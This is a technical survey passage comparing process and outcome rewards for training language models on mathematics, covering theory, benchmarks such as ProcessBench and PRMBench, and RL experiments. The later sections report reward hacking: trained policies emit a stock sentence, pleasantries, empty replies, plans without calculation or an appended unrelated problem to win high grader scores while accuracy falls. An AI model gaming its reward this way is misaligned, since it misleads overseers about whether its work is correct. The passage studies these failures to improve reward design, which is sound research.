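*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from step rewards with learning from their totals. The learner has a fixed set of solutions from an earlier policy, with either the true reward of every step or only the sum for each solution. If it has only the sums, it can fit a function that scores each step so that the scores in each solution add up as closely as possible to the recorded sum. It can then use these scores in place of the missing step rewards.

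The estimated scores could be too high on one step and too low on another, so that the errors cancel in the data but not in a new policy's solutions. Jia and colleagues proved that such cancellation is limited if what follows a state depends only on that state and not on the route to it. Many different beginnings then lead to the same state, and many different endings follow it. If the errors on the beginnings varied widely, the endings could not cancel them all, and the sums would be wrong in the data too. Up to a constant, their bound on the error in a policy's estimated reward is

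$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions, |𝓡| the number of candidate scoring functions and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given state and how often the earlier policy did. Standard methods that learn from true step rewards need the same coverage, so learning from outcomes is harder by at most a power of H. That power can still matter. If H grows tenfold, the bound allows for a thousand times as many solutions to keep the error constant. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the factor.

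The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. Suppose a solution involves 20 choices between two options, the data contain every combination equally often, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state is only the number of choices made so far, C is 2. But in text the state is everything written so far, so the last state records all the earlier choices and C is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that write token by token. Outcome labels may still be no worse than step labels for such models, but the guarantee is weak for both.

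The theorem also leaves out exploration, because the dataset is fixed. A policy that learns from its own outputs must reach a right answer before it can learn anything from outcome rewards, whereas a step reward can credit a good beginning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the gap between outcome and step feedback can be exponential in this online setting. The theorem leaves out computation too. It counts solutions and assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting function, which GRPO does not try to do. And if lucky and sound solutions both earn a reward of 1, a policy cannot learn to prefer the sound ones from any amount of outcome data.

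### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing which policy is best. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the difference

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the differences cancel along a solution and leave the last potential minus the first. If every finished solution has a potential of zero, the extra reward always totals −Φ(question), whatever the solution contains, so the ranking of solutions stays the same. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong.

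Let the potential be the chance of reaching £60, and suppose it is 0.75 before the baker's first step. Using the invented completion counts from earlier, the flawed solution and a correct one earn these extra rewards:

| Step | Flawed: potential after step | Flawed: extra reward | Correct: potential after step | Correct: extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
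| 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 1 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (finished) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | −0.75 | | −0.75 |

The faulty division gets the largest penalty in the flawed solution. The step rewards total −0.75 in both solutions, so the correct one leads by the 1 it earns for its answer. That 1 also offsets the −1 on its last step. A remark that 160 is even would earn nothing. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a similar pattern for formal proofs, in which rewards are positive before the first error, negative at the error and zero afterwards. It treats this pattern as an ideal because nobody knows the true chance of success.

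Raw PRM scores are not differences of potentials, so padding can raise their sum. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer outputs or a delayed ending. The problem is older than language models. A program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards forever. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, adding differences of potentials is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the task.

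The guarantee is that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but shaping can still change how fast training finds that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. Training can therefore be faster or slower depending on how good the potential is.

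The theorem fits language-model training only loosely. Standard GRPO gives a whole output one advantage, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that the step differences then add up to the grader's score for the finished response, so the step-level information is lost. *TACO* (2026), which uses such differences with GRPO's normalisation, presents the theorem as an argument for soundness, not a guarantee.

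Papers also disagree somewhat about retraining the grader that supplies the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) prefers a fixed potential because the standard result doesn't directly apply to a changing one. The differences in potential still cancel if the same version of the grader scores every step of a solution.

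### Sum, minimum and average

When developers reward the PRM's scores directly, the rule for combining them affects how many steps it pays to write.

| Rule | One step at 0.9 | Five steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 | Five at 0.9 and five fillers at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Product | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

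If every step scores 0.9, padding a solution from five steps to ten doubles the sum. The minimum stays at 0.9, but each extra step adds another chance of a low score. If the PRM wrongly marks down one sound step in ten at random, the chance that a sound solution has no step marked down is 90% with one step, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The minimum can therefore favor solutions with fewer steps, and the product does so even without such mistakes.

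The average doesn't depend on length when all steps have the same score, but easy filler steps raise it and can hide a mistake. Adding ten remarks that each score 0.95 would raise the average of the baker's flawed solution from 0.65 to 0.85, while its minimum would stay at 0.20.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue for using the minimum step score in training because it keeps the reward within the range of a single step score, however many steps there are. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. They compared the minimum with summation on a nine-step solution whose first three steps were preliminary thinking. Summing the scores from each step onward gave those three steps values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and the other six negative values, which would teach the policy to think without solving. A softened version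 of the minimum gave all nine steps negative values, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step. In training, Cheng and colleagues observed thinking without solving, as well as outputs that shrank to one step or none.

### The chance of success and the change in it

PRMs trained on completions, such as *Math-Shepherd*'s, estimate the chance of success after each step. Jia and colleagues proved that maximising the sum of such values can lead to the wrong policy. In their counterexample, the policy makes two choices in a row. Going left leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and going right leads to a choice between 2/3 and 1/2, so the best route is to go left and then take the reward of 1.

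Suppose the step values come from a reference policy that goes left and always takes the worse reward at the second choice. Going left then appears to be worth 0, and going right 1/2. The step values add up to 0 + 1 = 1 for the best left-hand route and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for the best right-hand route. A policy trained on these sums goes right and gets a reward of 2/3, when it could have gotten 1 by going left.

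The problem disappears if each step is rewarded only for its improvement on what the reference policy would have obtained from the same point. The rewards then total 0 + 1 = 1 on the left-hand route and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 on the right-hand route. Jia and colleagues proved that this works with any reference policy if the estimates are exact. Otherwise, the possible loss grows with the size of the errors, the number of steps and the lack of coverage.

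### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs to predict this improvement, which they call progress. A step's progress is how much it changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, finishes the solution correctly. The policy still receives the ordinary outcome reward, plus each step's progress multiplied by an adjustable weight.

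A policy gains nothing from acting as its own prover. Policy-gradient training already compares a step with the policy's average prospects, so adding the policy's own progress only rescales the update. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so both measure progress close to zero everywhere. Setlur and colleagues proved that, for a small learning rate η, one update raises the policy's expected success by at least an amount proportional to

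$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here A^μ and A^π are the progress of step a from state s under the prover and the policy, and a ranges over the steps the policy might take. The variance is large when the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The second term turns negative when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps help. The bound does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy. The proof assumes exact knowledge of progress and a separate adjustable probability for every step, so the bound can help in choosing provers but does not guarantee results in real training runs.

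One simple prover is the policy itself with K attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For two steps with success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 under the policy, four attempts widen the gap from 0.05 to 0.16.

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the MATH dataset. For each model, they trained a verifier on over 300,000 partial solutions, using 20 completions of each to estimate its chance of success. They then ran beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. They ranked the candidates by a mix of chance of success and progress.

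According to the abstract, this was over 8% more accurate than best-of-n with an ORM and used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. The body of the paper gives higher efficiency figures, tenfold for the two smaller models and fivefold for the largest. Some of the gain may come from searching step by step instead of ranking finished solutions. But the mix was also eight times as efficient as beam search guided only by the chance of success, which is better evidence that measuring progress helps. A prover given 4 attempts worked better than one given 2 or 32, and the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

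The reinforcement learning runs started from the two smaller models, further fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training with progress rewards raised test accuracy by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Both results were more than 7% better than training on outcomes alone, and took about a sixth as many training steps. (The abstract gives over 6%, and five to six times the efficiency.) These are large gains for a PRM, but the training objective also included a check of final answers against a key, so the runs provide little evidence about a PRM as the only source of reward.

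Training failed when the reward was the prover's chance of success instead of its progress. Policies learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a reward because the prover could still succeed afterwards. One policy was asked how many committees of four a club of 25 members can form. It wrote down the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

### Why the labels go stale

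A chance-of-success label depends on the model that finishes the solution, so training can make it outdated. After the baker's faulty division, one completion in eight reached £60. If training teaches the policy to recheck its divisions, that might rise to six in eight, and the old label would penalize the step far too heavily. A prover built from the policy can also become worse at distinguishing steps. Suppose the prover makes four attempts with the policy and succeeds if any of them is correct. If training raises the policy's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.60 after one step and from 0.10 to 0.80 after another, the gap between the steps is then 0.20 for a single attempt but only about 0.02 for the prover.

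Labels from a fixed prover remain accurate for that prover, but they may become less useful to the policy as the policy changes. In Setlur and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the policy became stronger than either prover they tried within a few updates. The fixed verifiers still helped, and the 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both policies. Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover during training would help more, but they did not test this, and they consider how to choose provers for a changing policy an open problem.

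Even with a suitable prover, a trained verifier makes errors. Running fresh completions during training would avoid these errors but would take a lot of compute. With eight completions per step, a group of 64 five-step solutions would need 2,560 completions for a single question, and an answer key to check them against.

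## Tests on fixed solutions: finding errors and choosing answers with process reward models

Researchers usually measure a trained PRM's errors on solutions that other models have already written. They either test whether the PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution, or have it score several solutions to one problem and check whether the highest-scoring one has the right answer. The two tests often rank PRMs differently, and a PRM can be fairly good at choosing answers while missing most wrong steps.

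### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, to mathematics problems ranging from school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step or declared the whole solution correct. Three annotators read each solution, joined by up to two more if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

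A grader gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step where the first error occurs. In the baker's flawed solution, flagging step 4 instead of step 3 would count as a failure. The benchmark's main score, called F1, combines the accuracy on flawed solutions (a_f) with the accuracy on correct ones (a_c):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c}$$

This formula gives a low score to a grader that approves almost everything. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data. On Omni-MATH, it approved 95% of the correct solutions but located only 4% of the errors, which gave it an F1 of 7.7 out of 100.

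The two papers, which come from the same team at Alibaba, report these averages over the four sets of problems:

| Grader | How it works | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | prompted language model | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, filtered labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, filtered labels | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted language model | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompted language model | 61.9 |
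| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, labels from completions | 31.5 |

The best grader was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted to check the solution paragraph by paragraph, rather than a PRM. These scores date from December 2024 and January 2025, and general models have improved so much since then that they could probably score above 87.9. Specialised PRMs may have advanced less. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although the paper's new method did 4.2% better on the MATH problems.

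Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of errors in *PRMBench*. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert specific kinds of error, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition or a circular argument. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved just over 92% of the edits, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than errors models make on their own.

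PRMBench's score is a weighted average of the F1 scores for sound steps and faulty steps, and random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8. Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini shared the best model score of 68.8, though o1-mini attempted only 394 cases. The best PRM was again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with 68.2. This is useful confirmation because a different group built this benchmark.

Several PRMs approved nearly every step. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, for example, correctly judged 95% of the sound steps but only 13% of the faulty ones. Redundant steps were especially hard to catch, and even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on them, about the same as guessing. A PRM that judges only correctness understandably misses redundant steps, so it offers no protection against padding.

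### Choosing among several answers

A best-of-n test measures the share of problems where the PRM's top choice has the right answer. The baseline is a majority vote over the same solutions, and the ceiling is the share of problems where at least one of the n solutions is right.

Zhang and colleagues used both tests to compare sources of step labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from repeated completion, from an LLM judge and from people. For the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets.

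| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels produced the PRM that was best at finding errors, and did so with the least data, even though they covered only MATH problems and the benchmark includes harder ones. The noisier labels from completions were the worst for this task. In the best-of-8 test, completion labels on the team's own data gave the best result of the four PRMs, but the differences are only about a point, so the order could easily change. More importantly, a majority vote got 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs.

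Best-of-n can also make a PRM look better than it is, because right answers sometimes rest on wrong steps. A solution to the baker's problem might claim that 180 − 20 = 150 and that 150 ÷ 8 = 20, and still reach £60. Choosing this solution counts as a success in best-of-n, so a PRM gets no credit for detecting the mistakes and may score lower if it chooses a different answer. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

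Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on only the 521 such cases in ProcessBench. The original *Math-Shepherd* PRM located the error in 14% of them on average, and the PRM trained on PRM800K in 38%. No PRM from outside Zhang's group reached 50%. Many PRMs also seemed to choose solutions based on the final answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in over 40% of solutions. When the score for the whole solution is the minimum or product of its step scores, such a PRM works much like an ORM.

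To fix this, the team kept a training solution only if the completions and an LLM judge agreed on where the first error was. This retained about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them found errors far better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels clearly worked better than soft ones. Requiring more than one successful completion before counting a step as correct made the results worse. The filter barely changed best-of-8 accuracy, which again suggests that this test is insensitive to how well a PRM checks steps.

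The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models came from a larger version of this process. The table below compares them with other ways of choosing an answer, using the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as policies. The last column averages over six test sets, some of which are not among the seven used in the other columns.

| Method of choosing | 7B policy, 8 solutions | 72B policy, 8 solutions | 7B policy, 64 solutions |
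|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 69.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9% | 70.8% | 60.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, marking each step | 65.3% | 68.9% | not tested |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, comparing pairs | 67.6% | 70.3% | not tested |
| Ceiling | 74.7% | 77.5% | 76.3% |

With eight solutions to choose from, the smaller PRM beat a majority vote when the solutions came from the smaller policy, but not when they came from the larger one. With 64 solutions, it lost slightly to the vote. The larger PRM beat the vote in every case. With eight solutions, it did about as well as an ORM of the same size, but with 64 it did worse. That ORM had an F1 of only 38.9 on ProcessBench, half the PRM's, so a model evidently doesn't need to find the first error to choose good answers.

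An LLM judge was a reasonable alternative. QwQ did better when it compared solutions in a knockout tournament than when it marked every step and chose the solution with the highest share of correct steps. The tournament takes seven comparisons for eight solutions. But with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and the larger policy, comparing pairs got 67.7% and marking steps got 69.0%.

PRMs can also guide a solution while the policy is writing it, which an ORM is not designed to do. Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model propose eight candidates for each next step and kept the one the PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, this reached 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for an ORM choosing among eight finished solutions and 62.5% for a majority vote. They suggest that search might work better with a grader that predicts the chance of success. The larger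 gains Setlur and colleagues obtained are consistent with this.

Song and colleagues found no link between the two kinds of test across seven PRMs. The rank correlation between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy was −0.05. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, but chose slightly better answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. But all seven PRMs had best-of-8 averages between 72.7% and 75.1%, and a ranking based on such small gaps is unreliable.

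### Subjects beyond mathematics

Most comparisons of PRMs and ORMs use mathematics and train the graders on different models or data. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by training four kinds of grader from the same base models. Two were ordinary classifiers, an ORM and a PRM. The other two were a generative PRM, which writes a critique judging each step, and a generative ORM, which can reason freely in its critique but judges only the outcome.

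In mathematics, with human step labels, the results mostly supported PRMs. The ordinary PRM chose better answers than the ordinary ORM. Both generative graders did better still, with the generative ORM slightly ahead, but they took more compute to run because Lee and colleagues averaged verdicts from 16 critiques per solution. With only a few critiques, the generative PRM was sometimes less accurate than the ordinary graders at judging final answers.

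The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law and health. The ordinary ORM matched the ordinary PRM, the generative PRM did much worse, and the generative ORM was best overall. Solutions from several other models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rather than people, labeled the steps in this test, so the change of subject is not the only possible cause of the difference.

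Lee and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. The ordinary PRM got much worse, while the generative PRM was fairly robust. They attribute the generative PRM's poor results on MMLU-Pro to a filter similar to the Qwen team's, which kept a critique for training only if its verdicts matched the labels. A step-by-step critique of a long solution has many chances to disagree with the labels, so the filter removed many long solutions. It left 94,156 critiques for the generative PRM and 171,780 for the generative ORM. Filtering to make labels cleaner can therefore leave a PRM with too few examples of the solutions it will have to judge.

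They also argue that PRMs are inherently worse at judging long solutions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit, assuming its noise does not grow with length. In the experiments, the generative PRM's advantage over a majority vote shrank in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the ordinary PRM's advantage was almost unrelated to length (−0.06).

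Lee and colleagues base part of their case against PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. They regard these as solutions that recover from a mistake, and count it as an error when a grader rejects one. PRMs did poorly, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. But these are by definition the same cases on which Zhang and colleagues faulted PRMs for missing the wrong step. ProcessBench marks only the first error, so its labels don't show whether a later step corrected the mistake or the answer was right by luck. Whether a PRM should reject such a solution depends on whether the user wants a right answer or sound reasoning.

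ORMs make some use of the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of solutions with steps from other solutions, the ORMs judged the outcomes much less accurately. Based on all these tests, they recommend ordinary PRMs for short solutions with clean labels and little time for grading, and generative ORMs for long solutions or a mixture of subjects. Every question had a checkable answer, so the recommendation may not extend to open-ended work such as essays.

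### Solutions from reasoning models

Reasoning models write long deliberations in which they try an approach, reconsider it and start again. Ordinary instruction-following models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, so a high score there does not show that a PRM can judge these deliberations.

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested PRMs as guides for seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of instruction-tuned mathematics models, but did not help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse. To find out why, the team trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. These break down a network's internal activity into separate features that each respond to some pattern in the text. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation, rather than to mathematics. This is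 a plausible explanation for the poor results, but formatting doesn't necessarily determine 80% of the score, since a few mathematical features could have most of the influence on it.

The best-of-8 test by Song and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their solutions came from QwQ, a reasoning model, and all seven PRMs beat the majority vote by more than 16 percentage points on average. PRMs that were good at finding errors gained only about as much as those that were bad at it, so they may all have been detecting something simple, such as solutions that had gone badly wrong. PRMs can evidently help with some reasoning models' outputs, but a good score on ProcessBench doesn't reliably predict when they will.

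### Editing a solution to see whether the score changes

If a PRM checks reasoning, its score should stay the same when a solution is reworded and fall when the solution's logic is broken. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this by having GPT-4o edit ProcessBench cases in eight ways. They scored each case before and after the edit, using the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

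| Edit | Qwen: mean change | Skywork: mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

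Changes of style did not affect either PRM's scores, as should be the case, but the effects of broken logic were uneven. Qwen's PRM usually gave lower scores when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, whereas false assumptions hardly changed the scores from Skywork's PRM. A solution is worthless as an answer to an unrelated question, but on average, swapping in an unrelated question lowered scores much less than changing the numbers did.

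The paper reports conflicting results on which PRM handles unrelated questions better. In the table, Skywork's score fell by 0.20 on average and Qwen's fell further. In the text and an accompanying figure, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's stayed high. These results are hard to reconcile, so the test does not establish which PRM is better. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent text more than they verify reasoning. The large drops in Qwen's scores for changed numbers and false assumptions suggest that this conclusion is too broad, at least for that model.

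### Why a good test score may not survive training

The policy does not learn from the grader in any of these tests. Choosing the best of eight solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.2 nats by the formula from Gao and colleagues, and choosing the best of 64 corresponds to 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, towards solutions that a fixed test does not contain.

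ProcessBench consists of genuine attempts to solve problems, so it does not test how a PRM scores a reply that makes no mathematical claim. Such a reply contains no wrong step, and a PRM that checks only for errors might well give it a high score. Rare mistakes also have little effect on test accuracy. If a PRM misjudges a kind of solution that makes up one in a thousand test cases, it loses at most 0.1 percentage points. But if that kind of solution earns a high reward, training can teach the policy to write it every time.

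## Training experiments with process reward models

Researchers who train a policy against a PRM can track both the PRM's average score and the share of final answers that are correct. In mathematics, they can track correctness even when the policy is not rewarded for it. If only the PRM's score rises, the policy is exploiting the PRM.

Tiwari and colleagues followed up their tests with edited solutions by training a small model on PRM scores alone. Cheng and colleagues compared ways of turning step scores into a reward. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also compared ways of doing this, using generative PRMs (the method is called ScalePRM in a later version of the paper). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared a PRM trained on human step labels with one trained without any labels.

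| Study | Policy | PRM | Training problems | Reward from the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME 2024 | last step score (Skywork) or lowest (Qwen) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and -1.5B | their own, 7B, trained on PRM800K | about 8,000 from MATH | sum or approximate minimum |
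| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first fine-tuned on worked solutions | their own, 14B, generative | 17,000 | final verdict, alone or mixed with step verdicts |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | the same three as Cheng's | two, both 14B, with and without human labels | levels 3 to 5 of MATH | approximate minimum |

All the policies are Qwen2.5 models and all the problems are in math, so the results may not carry over to other models or subjects. Below, an "iteration" is one round of training and a "step" is a reasoning step.

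### High scores for wrong solutions

Tiwari and colleagues trained their policy with GRPO on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, using the PRM's score as the only reward. In the run with Skywork's PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or roughly one problem in 30. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

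The run with Qwen's PRM failed faster. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 iterations and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, which contains no mistake: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." GRPO could not correct this, since identical outputs get identical rewards and every advantage is then zero.

This PRM had done well on ProcessBench. Unlike the small Skywork PRM, it had also resisted a direct search for token strings that raise its score.

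To find out what the policy had learned in the Skywork run, the team had the policy's solutions to the AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, the rewording should not lower them.

| Solutions | Mean score from Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

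Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169. The paper claims that 43% of the gain was stylistic because rephrasing removed 43% of it.

Wording clearly mattered. In the earlier editing test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02. But the comparison lacks a control in which the untrained policy's solutions are rephrased and scored by the same PRM, so some of the 0.169 drop could be an effect of rephrasing any AIME solution.

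Much of the other 57% may also be exploitation rather than better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, and a wrong solution that has grown longer or gained more formulas keeps the extra length and formulas when someone rewords it. The 43% figure could therefore badly understate the total exploitation.

The flat accuracy curve is limited evidence against the PRMs, because a policy that solves one problem in 30 would also learn slowly if it were rewarded for matching an answer key. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy that way for comparison, and they report no repeat runs. The stronger evidence against the PRMs is that they gave near-perfect scores to solutions that were almost all wrong.

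### Replies that fool the grader

Cheng and colleagues used stronger policies and easier problems and got a similar result. All their runs that trained on PRM scores alone eventually broke down. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reward based on the minimum step score, training broke down at iteration 270, when the PRM's reward rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing.

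They attribute this to the way these PRMs score each step, without information about whether more steps will follow. A pleasantry does no harm at the start of a solution, so a high score for it is defensible, but it is worthless as the whole solution. The stock sentence in Tiwari's experiment exploited the same weakness. So did the policies that learned to open with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in the experiments by Setlur and colleagues, although the PRM there estimated the chance of success instead of correctness.

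Cheng and colleagues suggested generative PRMs as a possible remedy. Rahman and colleagues tried them, but the policy exploited them in a different way.

They built their PRMs without human labels or an answer key. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution 16 times. A majority vote settled whether each step was correct, and the team kept one written check that agreed with the vote on every step. They then trained three graders on checks of this kind:

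- an ORM that gives only a verdict on the answer;
- a PRM that marks each step and then gives a verdict;
- a PRM that also explains its judgement of each step (called PRM-CoT, for "chain of thought").

At first the reward was the final verdict, 1 or 0. With either PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 iterations, while accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell to nearly zero. The policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the question was how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and received the full reward. Training with the ORM also collapsed, but suddenly and only after about 400 iterations.

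The team stopped this with a format check. A solution received no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with no text after the answer. The check is ordinary code, so the policy can't pass it by writing persuasive text. But it doesn't make the PRM better at detecting which problem a solution answers, a weakness that Tiwari's editing tests had already suggested.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong number of steps

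Other failures would have happened even if the PRM had judged every step correctly. When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at iteration 25. By iteration 80 the policy averaged about 30% on their test sets, compared with 39.5% before any training. It had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it listed seven stages, from rewriting the terms to adding up the results, and calculated nothing. Every statement in such a plan can be true. The problem is summing the scores, which rewards each correct statement whether or not it helps solve the problem.

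Their replacement gives nearly all the weight to the worst step. It multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight that shrinks quickly as the score rises:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The experiments set T to 0.1. The baker's flawed solution has scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50. With this setting, the faulty division gets 94% of the weight, and the new rewards add up to 0.22, close to the minimum of 0.20. The rest of the training code can keep summing rewards.

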